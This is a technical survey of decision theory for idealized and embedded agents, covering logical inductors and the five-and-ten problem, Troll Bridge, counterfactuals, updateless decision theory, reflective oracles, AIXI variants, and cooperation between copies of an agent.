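Even with a logical inductor that reached good prices quickly, an agent would still need a rule for turning prices into actions. Any such rule has to compare the action the agent will take with actions it won't take. If the agent is a program, the axioms of arithmetic already determine what it does, so supposing it does anything else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues did not prove that a logical inductor handles such suppositions sensibly.

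The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from conditional prices. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the agent. An action's expected utility is the average of these utilities, each weighted by the outcome's conditional probability given the action (the price of the action and outcome together divided by the price of the action). Philosophers call this approach evidential decision theory because it treats an action as evidence about the world.

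### Taking five dollars forever

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant use it to show how self-knowledge can make a decision rule fail. An agent that is certain that it will take the five assigns probability zero to taking the ten, so its expected utility for taking the ten is zero divided by zero.

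An agent that relies on proofs can do worse than that. Suppose it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
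2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's own axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove "if this sentence has a proof, it is true" also prove the sentence itself. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

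Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a logical inductor may not avoid this trap, even though it uses probabilities. In the paper's example, the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the simplest agent settles on the five and never switches to the ten.

For example, suppose the price of "the agent takes the ten" is 0.001, and the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets 1" is 0.00001. The conditional probability that the ten is worth 1 is then 0.01. If the agent thinks the ten is otherwise worth nothing, its expected utility for the ten is 0.01, so it takes the five for 0.5. The theorems about logical inductors require the prices of things that don't happen to converge to zero, but they don't control the ratio between those prices. Dividing by 0.001 makes any error in the second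 price a thousand times larger. *Musings on Exploration* describes the same weakness in a related theory, where the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition becomes less likely.

Traders normally correct a mistaken price, but here they can't. A conditional contract on the ten pays out according to what the ten is worth if the agent takes it, and returns everyone's stake if the agent takes the five. Suppose a pessimistic trader keeps betting that the ten would be worth nothing. A better-informed trader can bet against it, but the agent takes the five, so both get their money back and can make the same bets the next day with the same result. The pessimist's bets about the five are accurate, so it doesn't lose money on those either.

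Whether the pessimist has enough money to outweigh the other traders depends on the order of the trading algorithm's list of traders. The first trader can lose up to $1 of the firm's $2, the second up to 50 cents, and each later one half as much as the one before. If the first ten places go to programs that all carry out the pessimistic strategy, the algorithm still produces a logical inductor, but those programs have $1.998 between them and all the other traders share about a fifth of a cent.

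In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat noted that this example can be fixed. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 1" has a short proof, so an inductor that gave proved sentences probability 1 and respected elementary logic every day would value the ten correctly. But the example represents harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

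Another commenter asked whether the problem depends on one trader having most of the wealth. Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often look at the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but called the question difficult. The commenter also suggested adding traders who bet that every action has some minimum probability. Eisenstat answered that the pessimist loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten, whatever probability the market gives that action.

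### Trying every action now and then

Garrabrant considers a rule called ε-exploration, which makes sure that the agent sometimes takes the ten. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" falls below some small ε, the agent takes the ten. The same rule applies to the five. Otherwise, the agent compares expected utilities as before.

Let ε be 0.01. The sentence "the agent takes the ten" now behaves like the self-referential sentence χ, since a price below 0.01 would make it true. The agent therefore takes the ten now and then, at times its own inductor can't predict. On those days the pessimist's contracts come due and it loses money. Garrabrant reports that the agent comes to take the ten on all but about 1% of days. (Strictly, the share of days on which it takes the five keeps returning to about 1% or less.)

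For this to work, the agent must explore at unpredictable times. If it knew when it was about to explore, it could treat those days as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. Being uncertain about its own action is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

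Exploration can also be fatal. An agent that has a 1% chance each day of pressing a button that destroys the world has about a 2.6% chance of getting through a year without pressing it.

A less obvious fault is that exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Garrabrant illustrates this with a bonus for predictability. The agent gets the value of its bill plus 100 times the probability its own inductor assigns to it taking the five. (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000 to keep it between 0 and 1.) With ε at 0.01, an agent that normally takes the five gets 5 + 99 = 104 when it isn't exploring, and one that normally takes the ten gets 10 + 1 = 11.

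The exploring agent ends up with 11. Each day, the inductor sets its probability before the agent chooses, and it can't predict whether the agent will explore. The bonus is therefore the same for both actions when the agent compares them, and the ten is worth 5 more. The agent learns to take the ten, and the bonus disappears.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize alone. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday case, in which someone applying to be a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may forgive it, so the applicant profits. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it would not get the job.

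### The troll under the bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem is harder because correct reasoning from its axioms leads the agent to the wrong choice. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and that outcome is worth −10. Demski credits the results on this problem to Eisenstat.

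The agent gives probability 1 to anything it has proved. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. It also follows the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it is certain it won't take. This rule is similar to exploration but stricter. It prevents the agent from knowing in advance that it will reject an action, which protects it from the kind of proof that led to taking the five dollars. The troll considers the chicken rule a bad reason for crossing, and any other reason good.

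Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that T has a proof which the agent has found, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent respects proofs, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. The only other thing in its program that could make it cross is the chicken rule. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
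4. A proof of T would therefore make T true. The agent's axioms prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove T.
5. The agent finds the proof, becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, and stays.

If the axioms are consistent, the agent never becomes certain that it won't cross, so the troll would never have had a reason to act. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because the agent is certain of the explosion and never weighs the risk. It would give up a gain of 10 even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

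Some readers have defended the agent by arguing that someone who knew its program and saw it start to cross would be right to conclude that its reasoning had broken down. Demski agrees, but thinks this is the wrong inference for the agent to make while deciding. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only poor players give up their queen and a poor player would play the remaining moves badly.

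Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can treat exploring as a bad reason too. A simple agent that learns only from rewards may then never learn to cross, but if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it will cross and keep crossing. The agent that reasons about proofs stops crossing regardless of its initial beliefs. Demski states, without including a proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, then notice the proof against crossing and stop. A commenter on an earlier version of the argument doubted it, and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants the agent to cross.

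### What each way out gives up

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge and still respects logic. A counterfactual is a judgement about what would happen if the agent took a certain action. The simplest rule uses conditional probabilities as counterfactuals, and most proposed solutions let the two differ.

| Way out | What it gives up |
|---|---|
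| Learn from rewards and ignore proofs | An account of how an agent that reasons logically should decide |
| Follow logic only loosely | The principle that following logic more closely improves beliefs |
| Drop the chicken rule and exploration | Protection against false conclusions about actions the agent never takes |
| Permissive counterfactuals | Any required match between counterfactuals and conditional probabilities |
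| Restrictive counterfactuals | The rule that a proof of "crossing leads to disaster" settles what to expect from crossing |
| Basic conditional bets | The definition of conditional probability as one price divided by another |
| Accept the result | The 10 points for crossing |

Permissive counterfactuals have only one firm requirement, which is that the counterfactual for the action the agent takes must agree with what then happens. Under this approach, the Troll Bridge argument fails at its second step, because the agent could have a proof of T and still expect 10 from crossing. Eisenstat favoured a similar approach for some time. Demski then argued that someone can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, and Eisenstat came to agree.

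Demski also doubts that such an agent can learn from experience. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. One trader bets that taking the large box alone yields $10 and taking both yields $1. This prediction is correct whichever the agent does. Another trader bets that the contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1 more than taking the large box alone.

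Now suppose the agent takes only the large box and finds $10. If the second trader dominates the market, the price for "what both boxes would have yielded" moves to $11. With a conditional contract, the first trader would get its stake back, since the agent didn't take both boxes. But no observation will ever settle a bet on a permissive counterfactual, so the first trader's money is probably lost for good. The agent may never learn that taking only the large box earns more.

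Demski therefore prefers restrictive counterfactuals, which should come to match conditional probabilities in situations that actually arise, though no rule of logic forces them to. In step 2 of the Troll Bridge argument, the agent could then expect 10 from crossing despite a proof of T, and cross for a good reason. The argument that T has a proof then fails, so the conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at 10. The two kinds of expectation would differ only in an imagined situation that never occurs.

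Basic conditional bets are another way to get the same result. Like ordinary conditional contracts, they return the stake when their condition fails, but a proof of T doesn't have to change their prices. Demski thought a logical inductor might support them, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct how. He thought the general approach had a high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals, but he had not built a working version.

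Researchers have also tried to train the counterfactuals directly. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a family of agents that use each other's past actions and traders' predictions to learn how to get what they want.

### Choosing before knowing

An agent that judged every action correctly could still earn less on average by acting on what it knows. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (Wyeth, July 2025) gives an example. A perfect predictor flips a coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the flip, a plan to refuse is worth $500 on average, and a plan to accept $5. But once the agent knows the coin landed on tails, refusing costs it $10 and gains it nothing.

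Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent refuses. A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might learn, and the agent picks the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it had before learning anything.

This also lets an agent keep secrets. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on low cards, but Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card, or 50 cents per card on average. If she hides every card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. She therefore does better on average by hiding low cards, even though she would lose nothing when she showed one.

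Garrabrant builds a similar problem out of two logical inductors, an agent and a much more powerful predictor. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent takes either a five or a ten and gets the value of that bill. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the five if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which yields 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. But the agent can't get the bonus when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't change what it would have done on 0. An agent that acts on what it knows therefore takes the ten almost every time and gets about 10.

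A Bayesian agent could solve this by consulting its prior, but a logical inductor has no such prior. Its early prices are not well considered, and it does not derive its later beliefs from them by conditioning.

It is also unclear which parts of mathematics an updateless agent should ignore. Suppose the predictor uses the parity of the 10^100th digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has learned that the digit is odd. To honour a deal it would have wanted when both answers seemed possible, the agent has to consider what its policy would achieve if the digit were even, although no consistent world has an even digit there. If it ignores the answer but keeps the axioms and enough time to calculate, it will find the answer again, and if it ignores the axioms too, it has little left to reason with. *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* leaves it unclear whether the agent should be able to discover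 the digit's true parity. It suggests that the agent would eventually find an even digit in the imagined even case and an odd one in the odd case.

One compromise makes the agent mostly updateless. On day n, it chooses its policy with the beliefs it had on some earlier day f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, then on day one million the agent uses its beliefs from about day 20, and the theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about the beliefs on that day. A slower-growing f lets the agent honour more of the deals it would have wanted to make, but makes it rely on worse mathematical beliefs.

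Demski and Garrabrant also object that an updateless agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation the agent might face, while an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had named the choice of policies and counterfactuals about logic as promising paths for research, but logical induction, introduced the next year, did not provide a theory of either.

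### Whether an agent should want to be updateless

Wyeth doubts that researchers should try to build such agents. In an earlier post from 2025, Wyeth argued that UDT takes the demand for consistency too far. Ordinary learners can recover from a bad prior, but an updateless agent keeps acting on it. If it also ignores what it has learned about logic, it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth would rather an agent choose its policies using everything it knows at the time.

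*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* adds an objection from the designer's point of view. An updateless agent gives things up in the actual world to benefit worlds that were possible under its prior. Its designers may already know that those worlds are not real, in which case they lose what the agent gives up and gain nothing. Wyeth concludes that agents should keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. Wyeth accepts that a powerful agent would want to commit to policies for the future, but sees no strong reason for it to discard what it has already learned.

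The usual reply is that if an agent would rewrite itself to be updateless, its original design was flawed. A design "tiles" if an agent built on it would choose to keep it in its future selves and successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Wyeth doesn't consider tiling essential. A designer could prevent an agent from changing its own program until it is about as capable as a person, or give it a prior that makes it cautious about such changes.

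Wyeth and Garrabrant also disagree about how often these problems come up. Wyeth thinks there are essentially no Newcomb-like problems in the real world, except perhaps for people who are bad at lying about what they would have done. Garrabrant thinks situations like the hidden bit come up all the time, and gives poker and plausible deniability as examples. Wyeth's exception covers much of what Garrabrant has in mind, since it concerns people whose intentions others can read. The same applies to a program whose source code others can inspect. But these examples support committing to a policy before a deal or a game begins, which Wyeth accepts, and don't show that an agent should forget mathematics it already knew.

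### Promises in place of prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead of beliefs about sentences. Its agent faces one decision after another and isn't assumed to be logically omniscient. The agent uses hypotheses that predict rewards for decisions. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the high rewards they predict.

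In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis might promise 1 for taking the ten and another might promise 0.5 for taking the five. Both promises hold when the agent tests them, so the agent comes to follow the hypothesis that promises more. The pessimistic trader loses its influence, which came from an untested prediction about the ten, because the agent now has to test the promise of 1 however many other hypotheses contradict it.

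The agent can also run tests less and less often. If it tested a hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would test it infinitely often, but only 20 times in the first million days. Exploring at a fixed rate of 1% would take up about 10,000 of those days. The average daily loss from testing can therefore shrink to zero, as long as no single test does permanent damage.

That condition is serious because the agent must also test a hypothesis that promises a great reward for pressing an unknown button. If pressing it destroys the agent, the agent learns nothing. The requirement suits agents that can recover from their mistakes, and Kosoy's guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents have a similar limit.

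Predictors can still make a test misleading. In the game with the bonus for predictability, one hypothesis might be that taking the five earns 104. If the agent normally takes the ten and tests this hypothesis on a day when the predictor can't foresee it, the agent gets about 6, and the hypothesis appears wrong. The hypothesis holds if the predictor can work out the schedule of tests. So a test is reliable only if the predictor treats it like any other choice.

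Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of rationality applies directly to choices, unlike that of logical induction. But it deals with promises about rewards instead of general beliefs about mathematics, so it doesn't cover beliefs about a far-off digit of pi when no reward depends on it. They also prove a folk theorem about what several such agents can converge to when they interact. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain many outcomes, so rationality alone doesn't determine which one the players reach.

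### Whether the order of traders is a preference

In 2026, the MATS researcher who called the logical induction criterion overkill read Garrabrant's example differently. On this reading, the agent that keeps taking the five has not failed, because the order of its traders gives it a strong preference for the five. A utility function that ranks the ten higher doesn't describe this agent, and anyone who wants an agent that takes the ten can reorder the traders.

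This reading fits the researcher's wider project of treating preferences as an abstraction for predicting what an agent will do. Agents with different orders of traders could be equally rational by the logical induction criterion and still differ in character. The reading has some appeal when an agent can be observed only from outside, because an observer who saw the agent choose only fives could predict its next choice by assuming that it likes fives.

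But in Garrabrant's example, the agent's program includes a utility function, which it uses to compare the two bills. The agent takes the five because it falsely expects the ten to be worth nothing. One way to tell a preference from a mistake is to check whether the agent still makes the same choice once it has accurate information. If we add exploration and leave the traders in the same order, the pessimist loses its money and the agent learns to take the ten, so by this test taking the five was a mistake.

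Even if the larger bill were worth $10,000, the pessimist could go on betting that it would turn out to be worthless, and the agent would still take the $5. An observer would have to explain this choice by saying that the agent prefers $5 to any other sum, and would then wrongly predict what the agent does once it has tried the larger bill.

The researcher anticipated the objection that choices alone may not reveal what an agent really prefers. The reply is that if a preference caused errors in the inductor's predictions, some wealthy trader would push towards the ten and might eventually win. But this correction is missing here. The inductor correctly predicts that the agent will take the five and get 0.5. Its only error concerns the ten, and every contract on the ten is void, so no trader can profit from being right about it.

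Reordering the traders fixes the single example. To rely on reordering, a designer would need an order in which no pessimist has too much money for any decision the agent might face, and would have to choose that order before knowing what the decisions are.

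## Choosing actions among other agents with a reflective oracle

With a reflective oracle, players can hold consistent beliefs about one another and choose best responses to those beliefs, but they may still reach an outcome they all dislike. An agent that also has to predict itself may never try its best plan.

### Which equilibrium the oracle picks

Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 1. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 0.6, whatever the other does.

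Let the hunters choose as Fallenstein and colleagues' players do, by asking the oracle about a machine that compares the two actions. If player 2 hunts the stag with probability b, player 1's comparison machine favours the stag with probability

(b − 0.6 + 1)/2 = (b + 0.4)/2,

which is more than one half when b is more than 0.6. The same holds for player 2. Three kinds of reflective oracle are therefore possible. One sends both hunters after the stag, another sends both after the hare, and a third makes each hunt the stag 60% of the time. The hunters' programs are the same in all three cases. Both hunters prefer 1 to 0.6, but nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle favours the better outcome.

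Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. If each hunter had a private oracle, one oracle might lead its hunter to chase the stag while the other led its hunter to chase the hare. Each oracle would still be reflective about the machines that consult it, but the first hunter would chase the stag alone and get nothing. So when players know each other's programs, their coordination comes from the assumption that they share an oracle, which leaves the coordination itself unexplained.

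Players who learn from repeated play depend on the oracle less directly. They start out uncertain about each other's strategies and correct their beliefs as they play. Their initial beliefs partly determine which equilibrium they reach. If two short-sighted hunters each think at first that the other will probably hunt the hare, both hunt the hare and see their expectations confirmed.

The oracle still determines which strategies the players can consider. Every reflective oracle allows all strategies whose probabilities a program can compute to any precision, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether there are other strategies that every reflective oracle allows. A best reply to beliefs about the whole class of allowed strategies is generally not computable, so a player with one oracle may use a strategy that a player with a different oracle gives no weight to. The learning theorem explains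 how expectations come to agree only among players who already share a way of describing one another.

The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues find it sensible for an agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its world. This works even if the world doesn't consult the oracle, as long as that world is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Players who are missing from their own hypotheses

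In the grain of truth theorems of 2016 and 2025, a player's hypotheses describe its environment, including the other players, but not the player itself. Its actions are inputs from outside the hypotheses, like Alexei's button presses in the video game. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such players decoupled.

Demski and Garrabrant expect an embedded agent to reason about itself as another physical system, with parts that could be modified. A decoupled player can't do this, because none of its hypotheses allows for interference with its choices. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, however, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness. Their main reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate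 the agent and give a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. Their main reservation is that the agent has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

An obvious remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts (its observations and rewards). Researchers usually assumed this would fail without a reflective oracle. In the post announcing the paper, Wyeth (2025) reported finding no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

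Wyeth and Hutter therefore study joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's own actions count as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis assigns an action a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. When the agent takes that action, the odds of the first hypothesis over the second rise ninefold, which changes the agent's forecast of the next percept.

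Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so possibly none of them describes the full history correctly. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their very simple environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. This is the copying rule that Lattimore and colleagues studied, with actions in the odd places and rewards in the even ones. Their result implies that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. If its probability for the correct reward kept falling to 0.9, the probability it gave to the whole series of rewards would shrink by a tenth each time and approach zero. The original AIXI does learn the rule, because it gives this environment a fixed positive weight whatever the actions are.

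However, if the agent rescales its probabilities so that they always add up to 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment, even with adversarial actions. Whether this extends to environments with random elements is an open problem. The bad sequence of actions is also uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never choose it. An agent that always chose 1, the best action here, would produce a history that the mixture predicts well. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail, but they don't know whether the agent would act badly in reasonable environments.

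They also describe a mixture that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging. This mixture learns the copying rule whatever actions the agent takes, because it assigns each series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own mixture assigns it. The drawback is that it reweights its hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts, so the agent's actions no longer help to decide between them.

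A reflective oracle removes the original difficulty because the agent's hypotheses then include its own strategy. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the presumed failure of joint AIXI first motivated the study of AIXI with reflective oracles.

### Planning one step at a time

An agent that predicts its own behaviour doesn't have to plan all of it. Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI predicts its later actions and picks the best next step given those predictions. It keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on its percepts, and another about its own strategy, which it updates on its actions. The hope is that once the agent has learned that it always picks the best next step, its predictions will include a good second step, so its choice will reflect two steps of planning, then three, and so on.

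In July 2025, Wyeth combined this idea with a reflective oracle to define self-reflective AIXI, which uses a single mixture over actions and percepts and plans one step ahead. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the probabilities that one joint mixture and two separate mixtures give any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded in its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

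One-step planning doesn't assume that the agent will control its later actions. Suppose the robot at the nuclear site earns 10 points for working in a radioactive room, but half the time the radiation makes it do 30 points of damage instead. AIXI assumes it will work as planned, so it values entering at 10. With enough experience of such rooms, self-reflective AIXI predicts what it will actually do, values entering at (10 − 30)/2 = −10, and stays out.

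Self-reflective AIXI also copes with noise that occasionally replaces one action with another, but not with a fault that always swaps two actions. If it wants the first action, it selects the first, and the fault causes it to take the second. An earlier variant of AIXI by Wyeth and Hutter can correct for this by working out which actions it really chose. Wyeth accepts the difference, because a decision theory is meant to specify which action an agent wants if it has control.

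If such an agent read its own source code, it would presumably become certain of its future decisions. Its mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it wouldn't divide by zero as an agent in the five-and-ten problem might. Wyeth doesn't resolve what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero.

### Sink or swim

An agent that doesn't assume control of its later actions may also fail to trust itself. In an example that Appel suggested to Wyeth, an agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it could choose to sink after jumping into the water.

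Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1, and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability q after jumping, it values jumping at q, so it stays whenever q is below 0.5. Once in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and drowning 0. But since it never jumps, it never gets the evidence that would raise q. An agent that planned both steps would value jumping at 1 and jump.

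Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally needs a condition that excludes such cases. The condition limits the gap between the value of the best plan and the value of what the agent predicts it will do. Roughly, this gap must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent expects to take. If the agent has no further choices after staying, the gap after staying is 0, but the gap after jumping is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff mixtures don't satisfy it.

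Wyeth proposed a more transparent theorem for a deterministic environment. It concerns an agent that gives probability at least 1 − δ to the true account of its world and itself, in which it keeps following its own decision rule. According to the theorem, the agent earns almost as much as possible if δ is small enough.

Wyeth has since marked this theorem as broken. The proof unrolls the agent's estimate of an action's value one step at a time and assumes at each step that the estimate is close to the value of the best continuation. But the estimate can be far too low for actions the agent wouldn't take.

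The islands show how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of the true account, in which it stays where it is. Jumping contradicts that account, so the estimated value of jumping comes entirely from the other 1%. If hypotheses in which the agent jumps and sinks make up 60% of that remainder, and ones in which it jumps and swims make up 40%, the agent values jumping at 0.4. It therefore stays, as the true account predicts. Raising the 99% to 99.99% doesn't change the decision, because sinking still outweighs swimming in the remainder. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair it. Wyeth would also want such an oracle for games between copies of the agent, but had not studied one.

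Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent comes to act almost optimally by its own beliefs if its planning horizon keeps growing and its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Their result places no condition on the actions the agent avoids. But an agent that plans k steps ahead assumes that it controls its next k actions, and this same assumption sends AIXI back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

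### A grain of truth for embedded agents

Meulemans and colleagues generalize these ideas to many agents at once. Each of their hypotheses is a universe, which produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They state a new version of the grain of truth problem, which asks for a class of universes that meets two requirements:

- It contains every computable universe.
- It contains every universe in which agents of this kind, with Solomonoff-style priors over the class itself, act in a computable environment.

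The class should also include uncomputable universes only as far as the second requirement makes them necessary.

Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions. One extends the reflective-oracle construction from strategies and environments to whole universes. The other uses a new oracle that gives access to what they call a reflective universal inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle answers questions about only one predictor, such as "after these bits, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The predictor is a mixture of all the machines that may consult this same oracle, under a restriction on how often they do so. This definition is again circular, but they prove that an oracle satisfying it exists.

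| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any machine | The forecast of one universal mixture |
| Machines that never answer | The oracle divides their missing probability among the possible outputs | The mixture leaves the missing probability out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Queries | No limit | Before its first query for each output bit, a machine must fix a maximum number |
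| Planning | Can be optimal over an endless future | Covers a finite number of steps |

The inductor leaves out the missing probability, which keeps it closer to Solomonoff's original mixture. It is also closer to practical systems, which learn a single model and use it to make predictions. But it assumes even more agreement than a reflective oracle does, because the agents share a prior as well as an oracle. This makes it a less natural model of strangers who have to learn about each other.

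### Cooperating with a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate, because they treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

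The paper analyzes a repeated version of the game in which each player cares only about the current round. A player begins by assigning probability α to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same prior over strategies. Cooperating with a copy earns 2 points instead of 1, while cooperating with an independent player earns one point less than defecting would. The player therefore cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

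Two real copies always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a strategy defects for the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are α to (1 − α)m_k, so the player cooperates if

α > m_k/(1 + m_k).

Suppose α is 0.1 and m_k starts at 1, halves after each of the first four rounds to reach 0.0625, and then levels off at 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.111 after three rounds and 0.059 after four, so the players defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.04, they would defect forever, because the right-hand side never falls below about 0.048.

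The players are exact copies in both cases, and with either prior they eventually predict each other perfectly. The two priors also give any history the same probability to within a constant factor. So Wyeth's result that joint and separate mixtures agree to within such a factor doesn't mean that agents using them will act alike. Evidence from play corrects a prior's predictions of what happens, but not its predictions of what would follow from an action the agent never takes.

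Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a Solomonoff-style prior favours simpler universes, and a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that such a prior always links an agent's strategy to its environment to some degree, but this alone doesn't put α above the threshold in a particular game.

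Two new equilibrium concepts describe where such players end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player acts optimally given its beliefs, which may treat its own actions as evidence about the others, and actual play never contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the players also share a probability distribution over how their strategies might be related, which they use to infer what the others would be doing if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if copies act alike under that distribution. If the players' strategies are independent under it, the only embedded equilibrium is the usual Nash equilibrium.

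The convergence theorems need progressively stronger assumptions. In a known repeated game, players come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. The theorem for embedded equilibria also requires all players to start with the same beliefs about the universe. If their priors treat the players' strategies as independent, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do.

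Whether cooperation with a copy is rational depends on the decision theory. In each universe the agent considers, neither player's move affects the other's in the same round. The agent's choice changes only its estimate of which universe it is in. A causal decision theorist would call this estimate irrelevant, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it can lead to cooperation and partly because current AI models also work with conditional probabilities. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't refute the causal argument.

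A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. This hypothesis is false because the other player chooses independently, but the agent never observes anything that contradicts it. The embedded agent also cooperates, but with more accurate beliefs about its opponent.

### Whether this completes the work of 2016

In unknown environments, we can infer very little about how well players do from their convergence to a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic strategies, some set of beliefs makes those strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each player only has to believe that any departure from its strategy would be disastrous, as with the players who never learned that they were in matching pennies. The same is true of decoupled players, so self-prediction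 doesn't cause the problem.

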